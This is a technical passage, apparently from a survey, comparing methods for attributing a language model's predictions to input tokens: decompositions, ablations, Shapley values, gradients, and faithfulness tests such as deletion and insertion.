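whereas the token's share is $\alpha v$. If both tokens in the example had the value 2, the first would still have a share of 1.8, but removing it would have no effect. The shares add up exactly to the output in both cases, so an exact sum doesn't tell us what an intervention would do.

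This matters in indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the model should predict "Alice". Changing the second "Bob" to "Alice" makes "Bob" the right answer. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that some attention heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence, while other heads use the repeated name to direct them away from "Bob". The second "Bob" therefore matters largely because it changes where the copying heads attend. With frozen attention weights, "Alice" gets credit for being copied, but the second "Bob" gets none for changing where those heads attend.

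The same limitation could explain part of Oh and Schuler's weak result for pronouns. If an earlier name mainly affects which other words the model attends to, its share of the prediction will be small even if replacing the name would change the predicted pronoun. Their experiments can't distinguish this case from one where the model makes little use of who the pronoun refers to.

### CD-T: splitting the attention scores

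CD-T, which Hsu, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, doesn't freeze the attention weights. It carries a focus part $\beta$ and a remainder $\gamma$ through the network, as the original CD does. An attention head computes its score for a pair of positions from a *query* vector at the position that attends and a *key* vector at the position it attends to. CD-T builds the focus part of the head's output from the focus parts alone:

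$$\beta_{\text{score}} = \frac{\beta_{\text{key}} \cdot \beta_{\text{query}}}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \beta_{\text{weight}} = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta_{\text{score}}), \qquad \beta_{\text{out}} = \sum \beta_{\text{weight}}\, \beta_{\text{value}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vector and the last sum runs over positions. The rest of the output goes to the remainder. CD-T divides biases between the two parts in proportion to their size.

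Under these rules, splitting the scores doesn't necessarily bring the share closer to the effect, which is 2.7 for the two-token head. Scores of 2.2 and 0 produce weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the first token and the query both belong to the focus, the focus part is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, the same as with frozen weights. If the query comes from outside the focus, both focus scores are zero, so the softmax gives each token a weight of 0.5 and the focus part falls to 1. In a text of 20 tokens, the same case would give each token a weight of only 0.05, regardless of what the head attended to.

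Hsu and colleagues apply CD-T to attention heads, not input tokens. The focus is the difference between a head's output and its average output on reference texts, and they trace this difference forward to find *circuits*, small groups of components that carry out a task. They used three tasks for which other researchers had already worked out circuits by hand:

- IOI, in GPT-2 small.
- "Greater-than", also in GPT-2 small, where the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.
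- Docstring completion, where a four-layer model without feed-forward networks predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

CD-T's ranking separated the heads in the hand-made circuits from other heads with an average ROC AUC of 97%, where 50% is chance. CD-T took seconds, while ACDC, which prunes a model by activation patching, often took hours and was no more accurate. EAP, which approximates patching with gradients, was about as fast as CD-T but slightly less accurate on IOI and greater-than.

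CD-T's best circuits contained 0.4% of the model's components for IOI, 5.5% for greater-than and 31.3% for docstrings. They reproduced the model's performance better than at least 80% of random circuits, even when the random circuits contained about 60% of the model. The hand-made circuits did better than CD-T's at the same size.

Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. On docstring examples that the full model always got right, one CD-T circuit kept most of the average score (3.24 out of 3.66) but chose the right variable only 57% of the time.

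The agreement with hand-made circuits supports CD-T, since researchers built those circuits largely through interventions. But it doesn't show that CD-T scores input tokens reliably, because the tests measured only whether it found the right heads.

### DePass: splitting each neuron's output

*DePass*, by Hong, Jiang and colleagues, goes back to frozen attention weights and divisors. It also freezes each neuron's activation and divides it among the tokens by a softmax. If token $m$ contributes $y_m$ to the neuron's input, its fraction of the output is

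$$\frac{\exp(y_m)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(y_{m'})}$$

The GELU neuron with inputs of 3 and −2 shows how much the choice of rule matters:

| Rule | Token A | Token B | Bias part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent (Oh and Schuler) | 3.25 | −2.17 | −0.24 | 0.84 |
| Line through the origin (Modarressi and colleagues) | 2.52 | −1.68 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Softmax fraction (*DePass*) | 0.836 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Effect of setting the token's input to zero | 0.89 | −2.15 | – | −1.27 |

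Each of the first three rows adds up to the neuron's output. DePass comes closest to A's effect, but it gives B a tiny positive share even though B lowers the neuron's output, because softmax fractions can't be negative. They can't be zero either, so a token that contributes nothing to a neuron still gets some of its output. In a text of 20 tokens, if one token contributes 3 to a neuron and the others contribute nothing, that token gets only 51% of the output.

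With fixed slopes, a word's share is the sum of its tokens' shares, but this isn't true of DePass. In one example, the two tokens of "Catalonia" score 6.16 and 1.27, a total of 7.43, but the word scores 6.38 when DePass treats it as a single unit from the start.

Hong and colleagues tested DePass on IOI and on factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by", using Llama-2-13b-chat. They compared it with three gradient-based and three attention-based methods by masking the tokens each method scored highest. Masking the tokens DePass scored highest reduced the probability of the correct answer substantially more than masking those the other methods scored highest. When they kept only the highest-scoring tokens, all the methods gave similar results, and the attention-based ones did slightly better.

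They also compared three rules for dividing the neurons' output on the factual prompts, this time with Llama-2-7b-chat. Masking the top 10% of tokens reduced the probability of the correct answer by 80.8% with the softmax rule, 64.8% with a rule that shifts and rescales the inputs, and 59.4% with a proportional rule. They describe the softmax rule as heuristic in origin, so the evidence for it comes from tests like this one. The size of the gap also shows that the attribution depends heavily on the choice of rule, even with the attention weights frozen.

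DePass's scores for "The capital of France is" show why the choice of logits to compare matters. The table gives the scores for two possible next tokens and the difference between them.

| Token | "Paris" | "known" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | −0.30 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| The | 1.20 | 1.91 | −0.71 |
| capital | 8.94 | 6.00 | 2.94 |
| of | 1.02 | 1.41 | −0.39 |
| France | 5.06 | 1.80 | 3.26 |
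| is | 1.20 | 1.41 | −0.21 |
| Sum | 17.12 | 12.62 | 4.50 |

"Capital" contributes most to the logit of "Paris", but it also contributes a lot to the logit of "known". "France" contributes more to the difference between the two logits. Since probabilities depend on differences between logits, the last column better explains why the model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "known".

### Unpack: following queries, keys and values

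*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents Unpack, a method that starts from the predicted token's logit and works backwards. At each attention head, it divides the credit among the positions the head read from. It then passes the credit to the earlier components that produced the head's queries, keys and values, until all of it reaches the input tokens. A token can therefore get credit for changing where a head attends.

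The division again relies on conventions. The full version splits a head's credit equally among the query, the key and the value, but nothing about the head makes an equal split the right choice. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum would produce huge shares, so Unpack sets a minimum size for the divisor. The token scores then add up only approximately to the total credit.

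Chen and colleagues tested six versions of Unpack on 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. The best full version gave the correct name the highest score on 97% of prompts, while the matching version that followed only keys did so on 21%. Much of that gap comes from the start-of-text marker, which often absorbs attention. Leaving it out changes the figures to 98% and 58%. None of the six versions follows only values, as the methods with frozen attention do, and the token test included no other attribution method. The results therefore don't show whether Unpack's token scores are better than those of DePass or Oh and Schuler.

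In a second test, Chen and colleagues examined the subject's name, "Bob" in the earlier example. They decomposed the logit of "Bob" minus the logit of "Alice" and measured each position's share of the total positive credit. The first "Bob" received 22.2% and the second 7.3%. In control sentences with three different names, the last name received 23.9% when it was the target and 8.7% when the target was another name. Unpack therefore distinguishes two occurrences of the same word, giving the second about as little credit as an unrelated name. This fits the earlier finding that the repetition makes the model less likely to predict "Bob".

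The gap between the two occurrences also appeared in all five Pythia models tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It was smaller at 2.8 billion than at the neighbouring sizes. The correct name had the highest score on every prompt in the models with at least 410 million parameters.

Unpack also recovered the three connections between heads that Wang and colleagues reported, each through the expected route. For example, the heads that direct attention away from the repeated name appeared among the main influences on the copying heads' queries in every case. But IOI prompts are short and researchers already know the circuit, so Unpack may work less well on ordinary text.

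### When the share is the answer

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Unpack describes what the model computed, not what it would compute if something changed, and they see it as complementary to intervention. This is a reasonable reply to the attention-head example, because the first token did send 1.8 through the head in the original run, while the effect of 2.7 depends partly on a second run in which the head attended to something else.

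Suppose a user gives a model a document containing a date that the model also learned in training. Deleting the document might not change the model's answer, but a decomposition could still attribute most of the date's logit to the document's tokens. The decomposition helps show whether the model copied the answer from the document, but to find out whether the document was necessary, we need to delete it and run the model again.

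Shares also help trace a signal inside the model to its source. Hong and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect untruthful content in the hidden vectors, then used DePass to find which input tokens contributed to that signal. They compared this with TACS, an earlier method that masks the tokens whose own vectors look untruthful. The table shows accuracy on questions preceded by a false statement, from the CounterFact dataset.

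| Model | No false statement | False statement | Masking with TACS | Masking with DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 57.5% | 10.2% | 25.7% | 43.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8b-Instruct | 60.6% | 3.3% | 16.0% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 39.4% | 6.5% | 23.9% | 29.7% |

Information from an earlier word can make a later word's vector look untruthful, so tracing the signal back should help to find the source. DePass did better than TACS in ten of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. TACS did better in the other two, which were both Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The experiment used decomposition to choose the tokens and then tested that choice by masking them, which is an intervention.

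Decomposition can also narrow down which tokens to test. Deleting each of 1,000 tokens separately takes 1,000 extra runs, whereas a token-wise decomposition takes only one. Oh and Schuler point out that this run requires more computation. At every layer, it has to keep a separate vector for each earlier token at each position, which comes to about 500,000 vectors instead of 1,000.

Even as a description of a single run, the shares may not be unique. The three rules for the GELU neuron describe the same run but give A shares ranging from 0.84 to 3.25. The attention head has a similar problem. Suppose another network adds 1 to every token's value through the embeddings, then subtracts 1 from the head's output with a bias. The values are now 3 and 0, and the output is still $0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 0 - 1 = 1.7$. Removing the first token still gives −1, so its effect remains 2.7, but its share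 has risen from 1.8 to 2.7. The decomposition gives the token different shares in the two heads even though they respond identically to every change in the input.

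## Changing the input tokens and testing the scores

Changing the input and running the model again requires no rules for splitting gates, neurons and attention weights. The experimenter compares two actual model outputs, but still has to choose how to remove a token.

### Five ways to take a token away

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the text and $f(x)$ the output to explain, usually the log probability of one target token. The effect of token $i$ is $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the text with token $i$ changed.

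| Change to token $i$ | Question it answers | What else it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | What would the model predict if the text lacked this token? | Later tokens move up one position, and the text may become ungrammatical |
| Replace its vector with zeros | What if this position held no content? | No real token has this vector, so the model never met it in training |
| Put in a fixed substitute, such as a padding token | How does the token compare with the substitute? | The substitute has effects of its own |
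| Swap it for a minimal pair, such as "boys" for "boy" | Does the output depend on this one difference? | Other words may no longer agree with the new one |
| Average over sampled replacements | How much depends on knowing which token stood here? | Little, if the replacements fit the context |

In the last case, $f(x')$ is the average $\sum_w q(w)\, f(x_{i \to w})$, where $x_{i \to w}$ is the text with $w$ at position $i$ and $q(w)$ is the probability of drawing $w$.

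Changing a token can disturb the prediction by more than the effect one wants to measure. For example, deleting "is" from "Either Socrates is mortal" leaves a string that rarely occurs in English. If "or" then becomes less probable as the next token, the reason may be that the model no longer recognises a clause, and deleting a different word might have had the same effect.

Replacing a token's vector with zeros keeps the text at its original length, but it isn't equivalent to removing the token. In the attention head from the previous section, the weights were 0.9 and 0.1, the values were 2 and −1, and removing the first token had an effect of 2.7. If the first token's vector is set to zero instead, and the layer adds no biases, the token's value and attention score are both zero. The softmax still gives a score of zero some weight, and because the second token's score was also zero, each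 token gets half the attention. The output falls from 1.7 to −0.5, an effect of 2.2.

Minimal pairs keep the text natural, but sometimes this requires changing more than one token. In "The boy who likes the car greets", changing "boy" to "boys" leaves "likes" in the wrong form. Changing "likes" to "like" restores the grammar, but then the effect can't be attributed to one token. A swap also measures only the difference between the two words' effects. "Boy" and "boys" both make a verb likely, and that shared influence cancels out.

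Averaging over replacements has the opposite weakness. If the context makes a token easy to predict, nearly every sampled replacement is the original token, so the score is close to zero even if the model relies on that token.

### A name that occurs twice

A model might give a name a probability of 0.90 after a text that mentions it twice. Removing either mention alone lowers the probability to 0.89, but removing both lowers it to 0.05. Removing one token at a time therefore gives each mention a score of only 0.01, about what a comma might get, even though the two mentions together account for almost the whole prediction.

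In the earlier example with tokens A and B, single removals added up to 1.50 out of a total rise of 0.85. Here they add up to 0.02 out of the same 0.85. The interaction is

$$0.90 - 0.89 - 0.89 + 0.05 = -0.83$$

and it is negative because either mention is enough on its own. Measuring in logits doesn't help, since removing one mention costs 0.11 and removing both costs 5.14.

The remedy that needs the fewest runs is to test both removing and adding tokens. Adding one mention to the text that has neither raises the probability by 0.84, which reveals the redundancy. In a longer text, the addition test blanks every token and restores one at a time, so the two tests together take about $2n$ runs instead of $n$. Addition alone can miss tokens that work only in combination, as the low scores of A and B under addition showed.

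Removing tokens in groups works well if the groups are known in advance. Removing every mention of a name, or a whole sentence, takes one run per group. Otherwise, the number of runs grows quickly with group size, since a text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

Shapley values give each mention 0.425, the average of 0.84 and 0.01. They can be estimated by adding the tokens one at a time in $m$ random orders. For $n$ tokens, this takes $m(n-1) + 2$ runs, because all orders share the empty and the full text. With 1,000 tokens and 100 orders, that is 99,902 runs. Even then, the typical error is about 0.04, because each order gives a mention either 0.84 or 0.01. Most of the runs also use a text with many tokens missing, so the score averages over the model's behavior on such texts.

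*JoPA* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) looks directly for a few pieces of the prompt that jointly influence a model's whole response, not just one next token. It treats this as a combinatorial optimisation problem and searches with a probabilistic algorithm. Testing every combination would take many runs of the model even for short prompts, since 100 tokens contain 161,700 sets of three and each set takes a run. The search tries only some of the sets, but it has to be able to test removing several tokens together. A procedure that removes the one token whose removal changes the response most, keeps it out and then looks for the next might never try the two names, because removing the first one barely changes anything.

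### Averaging over the whole vocabulary

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* carries out the averaging exactly. Let $p$ be the prompt and $r$ the response. The score of token $i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_w P(r \mid p_{i \to w})\, B_i(w)}$$

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The weight $B_i(w)$ is the probability that $w$ stood at position $i$, given the rest of the prompt. A language model reads only forwards and doesn't output this probability, but Bayes' rule supplies it:

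$$B_i(w) \propto P(w \mid p_{<i}) \; P(p_{>i} \mid p_{<i}, w)$$

The first factor is how likely $w$ is after the preceding text, and the second is how likely the following text is after $w$. The model computes both, and no separate model has to supply the replacements. The prompt keeps its length, so the other tokens keep their positions.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", the response is "Paris", and "France" and "Italy" are the only plausible words in that position, equally likely given the rest of the prompt. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.90 with "France" and 0.02 with "Italy", the denominator is their average, 0.46, and the score is $\ln(0.90/0.46) = 0.67$. Swapping "France" for "Italy" would give $\ln(0.90/0.02) = 3.81$. The first score is lower because the original token has half the weight in the average.

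The denominator always includes the original token's own term, $P(r \mid p)\,B_i(p_i)$, so the score $A_i$ can't exceed $-\log B_i(p_i)$. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 90% predictable, its score is at most 0.105, however strongly the response depends on it. When a name is repeated, the other mention lowers its score both by keeping the response probable and by making the missing name easy to guess.

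A negative score means that typical replacements would make the response more probable than the actual token does. In a prompt with the labels "Passage" and "Question", Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered a question about the launch of the Cassini probe with a garbled string that contained the right year. The second token of "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's weights favoured a replacement that looked like the end of "Sentence", so the researchers changed the label to "Sentence". The model then answered, "The answer is 1997".

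The method takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, so a prompt of 20 tokens takes about a million runs. The paper suggests restricting the sum to the most probable tokens in future. The tests covered only seven prompts and eight models, none with more than 1.7 billion parameters.

### Gradients and curvature

A gradient estimates the effect of a small change without making it. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, start from the final hidden vector $y$ and the unembedding matrix $W$. The matrix $J_t = \partial y / \partial x_t$ describes how $y$ responds to small changes in the vector of the token at position $t$. The token's influence is

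$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^{\mathsf T} J_t \rVert_2$$

This is the largest shift along a direction $v$ that a small change to the token can cause, per unit of change. The choice of $v$ determines what the score explains:

- The Semantic Scope uses the target token's row of $W$ and measures the sensitivity of that token's logit.
- The Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small move of $y$ changes the whole distribution most. This is the leading eigenvector of $W^{\mathsf T}(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\mathsf T})W$, where $p$ holds the next-token probabilities.
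- The Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself. A longer $y$ scales up all the logits and makes the distribution more peaked, so this score measures influence on the model's confidence.

One backward pass gives the scores for all positions. In one example on an ordinary workstation graphics card, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds. Each score is a length, so it can't show whether a token raises or lowers a logit. It also covers small changes in every direction, and most of those directions don't lead to any real token.

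Gradients also fail to measure the repeated name's effect. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the two mentions, from 0 to 1, and let the name's logit be $5 \min(1, a+b)$. At full strength, $a + b$ is 2, so a small change in either mention leaves the logit at 5. Both gradients are therefore zero, although removing both mentions lowers the logit to 0.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, try to repair this kind of failure with second derivatives, which measure curvature. Their score for token $i$ is

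$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention-weighted flow that reaches the predicted position. $I_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two distributions differ) between the model's predictions with and without a mask over the token. The curvature term is

$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert \Pi_i H\, \Pi_i r_k \rVert_1$$

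where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the target's log probability with respect to all the token vectors, $\Pi_i$ keeps only token $i$'s part, and the $r_k$ are random vectors of 1s and −1s. For 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, $H$ would have about 4.4 trillion entries, so the method computes only its products with the random vectors.

The motivating example doesn't support the curvature term well. Pramanik and colleagues point to the function $\log(1+e^z)$ far below zero, where the gradient nearly vanishes although a large increase in $z$ still changes the value. At $z = -10$ the gradient is 0.000045, but so is the second derivative. Moving to $z = 5$ raises the function from almost 0 to about 5, an increase that neither derivative at $z = -10$ predicts.

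The repeated name causes trouble for all of HETA's terms except the attention flow. The projection on both sides of $H$ keeps the curvature within a single token's vector and discards the part that links two tokens, where their interaction would appear. The masking term covers only one token at a time, but masking one mention gives a divergence of 0.0005 and masking both gives 2.4, assuming the other candidates keep their relative probabilities. HETA also takes more compute than plain deletion, since the masking term alone needs one run per token, and Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge its higher runtime and memory use.

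The results are hard to assess. The test used 2,000 texts, each joining an irrelevant story to a science passage that answers a question, and measured the share of the score on the evidence minus the share on the story. The shares add up to at most 1, so the measure can't exceed 1, yet the reported values for HETA run from 4.25 to 5.10. HETA may still have ranked the evidence highest, but these figures can't come from the measure as the paper defines it.

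### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers usually check whether scores are faithful by ranking the tokens by score and then removing or restoring them. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring tokens and measures how far the target's probability falls. An insertion test starts from a blank text and restores tokens in the same order, or keeps only the top few, and measures how much of the probability returns. A stricter test, called infidelity, removes random groups of tokens and compares the actual change with the change predicted from the scores.

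*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by replacing token vectors with zeros. The paper's own method, LTP, is a decomposition that passes the target's unembedding vector backwards through the network, including the paths that set the attention weights. The table gives some of the results as areas under the probability curve. Lower is better when the top-scoring tokens are removed, and higher is better when only those tokens are kept.

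| Method | Facts: removed / kept | Questions on a passage: removed / kept | Film reviews: removed / kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.2 / 22.8 | 50.6 / 52.4 | 84.4 / 85.9 |
| Gradient | 12.1 / 22.9 | 50.0 / 46.7 | 84.5 / 84.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.9 / 24.5 | 17.9 / 79.5 | 81.3 / 92.4 |
| Mean attention | 6.6 / 25.8 | 17.1 / 89.5 | 79.9 / 91.4 |
| DePass | 9.2 / 25.5 | 19.3 / 78.5 | 85.5 / 69.7 |
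| LTP | 5.8 / 33.9 | 17.7 / 92.5 | 69.3 / 99.5 |

LTP did best overall, but its own developers ran the test. More surprisingly, average attention weights, which many researchers distrust as explanations, did better than DePass on all three datasets, and DePass did worse than a random order on film reviews. Yet DePass had beaten attention-based methods when its developers masked the top tokens for Llama-2-13b-chat, so a method's rank can change between set-ups.

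Without the random row, 14.2 would look like a success and 84.4 like a failure. Removing almost any token from a short factual prompt ruins the model's prediction, whereas reviews express their sentiment so many times that removing random words hardly changes the prediction.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, zeroing the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens in 1,000 passages. The Fisher Scope beat the much older method of multiplying the gradient by the input in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, but only by 0.02 to 0.11, with scores ranging from about 0.8 to 1.8.

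The Fisher Scope did at least as well as the Semantic Scope, even though only the Semantic Scope uses the target token. Liu and colleagues conclude that influence on the whole distribution is the better guide to causal relevance. But the test may not separate this from influence on the target. Zeroing a fifth of a passage damages every prediction, so a method that finds generally important words will lower the target's probability even if it finds nothing specific to the target.

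### Judging ablation by ablation

Deletion tests are partly circular. Suppose a method scores each token by how much the prediction's probability falls when the token's vector is set to zero. A test that zeroes each method's highest-scoring token will always rank this method first, even on an untrained network, because the method picks the token that causes the largest fall. If the test zeroes several tokens together, the method is no longer guaranteed to rank first, but it still has an advantage over methods that score tokens by deleting or swapping them.

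The same concern applies, less strongly, to HETA. Its token scores are based partly on how masking a token changes the output distribution, and its main tests measure how that distribution shifts when the input is perturbed according to the scores. On one dataset, HETA reached 10.3 with GPT-J, against 2.05 for the next-best method. Some of that lead may come from the similarity between the token scores and the tests.

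The number of tokens removed can also determine which method does better on the test. For example, the text with the repeated name might also contain a third token, C, whose removal lowers the model's output by 0.05. Single removal ranks C first and the two names after it, while Shapley values put the names first. If the test removes only the top-ranked token, single removal does better, because removing one name lowers the output by only 0.01. If it removes the top two, Shapley values do much better, because removing both names lowers the output by 0.85. Averaging over several cut-offs reduces this dependence but doesn't eliminate it.

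Testing gradients and decompositions by ablation is not circular, since neither defines its scores that way. But the test then measures whether the scores agree with one kind of ablation, which a decomposition is not designed to guarantee. A decomposition that splits the credit evenly between two mentions of a name may describe the computation well and still fail a test that removes one token.

It helps to test scores with a different replacement from the one used to compute them. For example, scores computed by replacing tokens with zero vectors can be tested by swapping in natural tokens. If a method does well with both replacements, its success is less likely to come from how the model responds to broken input. Alternatively, the experimenter can build texts in which they already know which tokens matter.

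### A password in 10,000 tokens

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, a 2025 conference paper, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid one sentence, "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'", in a long irrelevant passage and ended the prompt with a question about the password. After checking that the model answered correctly, they measured the *hit ratio*, the share of a method's total score that went to the opening instructions, the secret sentence and the question.

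| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Sampled Shapley values | 17.7% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| AT2, a linear model built on attention | 21.2% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 41.8% | 18.8% | 15.4% |

In prompts of 10,000 tokens, every existing method placed more than 94% of its score on irrelevant text, much of it on punctuation and common words such as "the". The relevant parts made up 0.72% of the prompt, or about 72 tokens. AT2 placed 5.6% of its score on them, so the average relevant token scored about eight times as high as the average irrelevant one. Irrelevant text gets such a large total because small scores add up over nearly 10,000 tokens. This matters most if one reads the scores as shares, and less if one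 only needs a ranking.

The hit ratio also rests on the assumption that the irrelevant text has no causal influence. That text shouldn't be a reason for answering "Yin", but it takes up attention, and removing it could well make the model more confident. A method that correctly detected this effect would lose points. A method could also get 100% by putting its entire score on the opening instructions.

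Attention Bias Optimization (ABO), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, gives every input token $i$ a number $\alpha_i$ and adds it to the token's attention scores in all heads and layers. It then adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where $y$ is the target token. The first term rewards biases that make the target more probable, and the second penalises raising too many tokens at once. The learned $\alpha_i$ are the scores.

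ABO had the highest hit ratio throughout, though at 10,000 tokens about 85% of its score still went to irrelevant text. It was also the most useful for pruning. When the researchers kept only the top 5% of tokens in long question-answering prompts, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% of the questions correctly with ABO's ranking, 36.2% with AT2's and none with the equal-score baseline.

But unlike the other methods, ABO finds tokens that would make the target more probable if the model attended to them more, including tokens that the model largely ignored in the actual run. Zhang and colleagues use such tokens to correct mistakes. They took 50 arithmetic problems that a model had got wrong by overlooking a word such as "remaining", raised the attention to that word by hand, and got 45 correct answers.

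### Two models, one passage

Companies often keep the internals of their strongest models closed, so researchers may try to explain them through open ones. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether deletion effects carry over from one model to another. They used eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They deleted one sentence at a time from each prompt and recorded the change in the log-odds between the two answers. Then, for every pair of models, they computed $r^2$, the fraction (from 0 to 1) of the variation in one model's effects that a straight-line fit from the other's could explain.

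Median agreement between models was 0.451 for sentences, compared with 0.718 for answers. Shuffled scores gave 0.175, and repeated measurements gave at least 0.913, so noise alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Models that agree on an answer often depend on different sentences. Some of the agreement on answers occurs because two competent models will both answer yes when yes is correct. Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap between the two kinds of agreement mostly disappeared.

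With single words instead of sentences, the median fell to 0.168. Chlenski and colleagues traced this largely to the direction of each word's effect. Deleting a word still moved two models' final vectors by amounts that correlated fairly well (0.538), but which answer the move favoured hardly correlated between the models (0.019). Most single words have little bearing on the answer, so their small effects may depend mainly on how each model handles a missing word. Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge that ablations can make inputs less like normal text. The result is a good reason not to transfer word-level scores from one model to another, though it doesn't prove that the scores are wrong for either model.

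Average attention weights agreed much more closely between open models, at 0.904, but explained much less of the variation in deletion effects, only 0.002. Mean attention did well in the tests by Jantsch and colleagues. The results differ partly because the two studies measured different things. Attention weights are never negative, while deletion effects here could favour either answer, and a method can find the few most important tokens without predicting the direction of their effects.

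A surrogate can work when one sentence in the passage strongly supports the answer. In the third of prompts where this was true, Qwen2.5-14B identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% by picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question. Qwen's accuracy on the other prompts was 47%. The tests excluded Claude and GPT-5, which don't provide the log probabilities needed for the comparison.

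### Formal limits

Any method that gives each token one score, and predicts a group's effect by adding the scores, must get some group wrong when tokens interact. In the text with the repeated name, for example, adding either mention alone raises the probability by 0.84, but adding both raises it by only 0.85. Two scores of 0.84 sum to 1.68, so no pair of scores can match all three effects. Internal components can interact too, so a complete causal account of $n$ of them takes $2^n$ runs, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution*.

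Bilodeau and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2024. A method that is both *complete* and *linear* can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how the model's output responds to changes near the actual input. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever one model's output is the sum of two others', its scores for that model are the sums of its scores for the other two. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy both conditions.

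An example with a single input conveys the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, and compare

$$f(x) = x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both functions rise from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so a complete method must give the input a score of 1 for both. But increasing $x$ slightly beyond 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$, and we can't tell from the score which will happen. With several inputs, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, which is why the theorem also requires linearity.

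A token's score for one replacement doesn't determine how the model would respond to another. Two models might both give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "France" and 0.1 after a blank, so "France" scores 0.8 in each. But if "Gaul" replaced "France", one model could still predict "Paris" while the other didn't. To find out, we have to run the models with "Gaul" in the input.

The theorem proves only that these methods can fail, and integrated gradients clearly beat a random order in most of the tests above. It also doesn't cover single deletion, which isn't complete, as the repeated name shows, or the lengths that Jacobian Scopes computes, which aren't linear. A deletion effect measures exactly how much one particular change to the input affects the prediction.

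Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their own method either. The method learns to rank internal components by training directly on the outcome the experimenter cares about, which is how well the model keeps its behaviour when only the top components stay intact. The scores only determine an order, so they don't have to add up to a particular total. Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended this kind of direct optimisation. However, the ranking depends on what replaces the other components during training, so it may be a poor guide when a different kind of replacement is used.

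## Which tokens trigger a memorised passage

A language model given the opening of a text from its training data sometimes reproduces the rest word for word. A few words of the opening might be enough to identify the text and trigger the recitation. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) looked for such words in GPT-Neo 125M, a small model trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of 13,450 Pile paragraphs and had it always choose the most probable next token. For 442 paragraphs, it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly.

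They then replaced the tokens of an opening with random ones, one at a time, and counted how many tokens the model got right before its first mistake. In one newsletter notice, replacing "email" lowered the count by 45, even though the word was about 20 tokens before the end of the opening. Often, a few distinctive tokens had effects like this. On average, later tokens had more influence than earlier ones, and memorised paragraphs were harder to disrupt than other paragraphs.

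The count stops at the first mistake, so a drop of 45 doesn't mean that 45 tokens depend on "email". Another memorised notice continues with "three actions in your inbox every week". After a change to the opening, the model wrote "03 in your inbox every week" and then carried on with the memorised text. The count fell from 50 to 0, although only the first words were different. To find out which later tokens depend on the opening, we have to test each one separately.

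### Patching one position at one layer

Activation patching makes such tests possible inside the model. It also goes by the names interchange intervention and causal tracing. The experimenter runs the model on the text of interest and records the probability of the target token, then runs it on a second text and stores the internal vectors. In a third run, on the first text again, the experimenter overwrites the vector at one position $j$ after one layer $l$ with the stored one:

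$$r_j^l \leftarrow \tilde r_j^l$$

The model computes everything after that point as usual, and the change in the target's probability is the effect of the patch.

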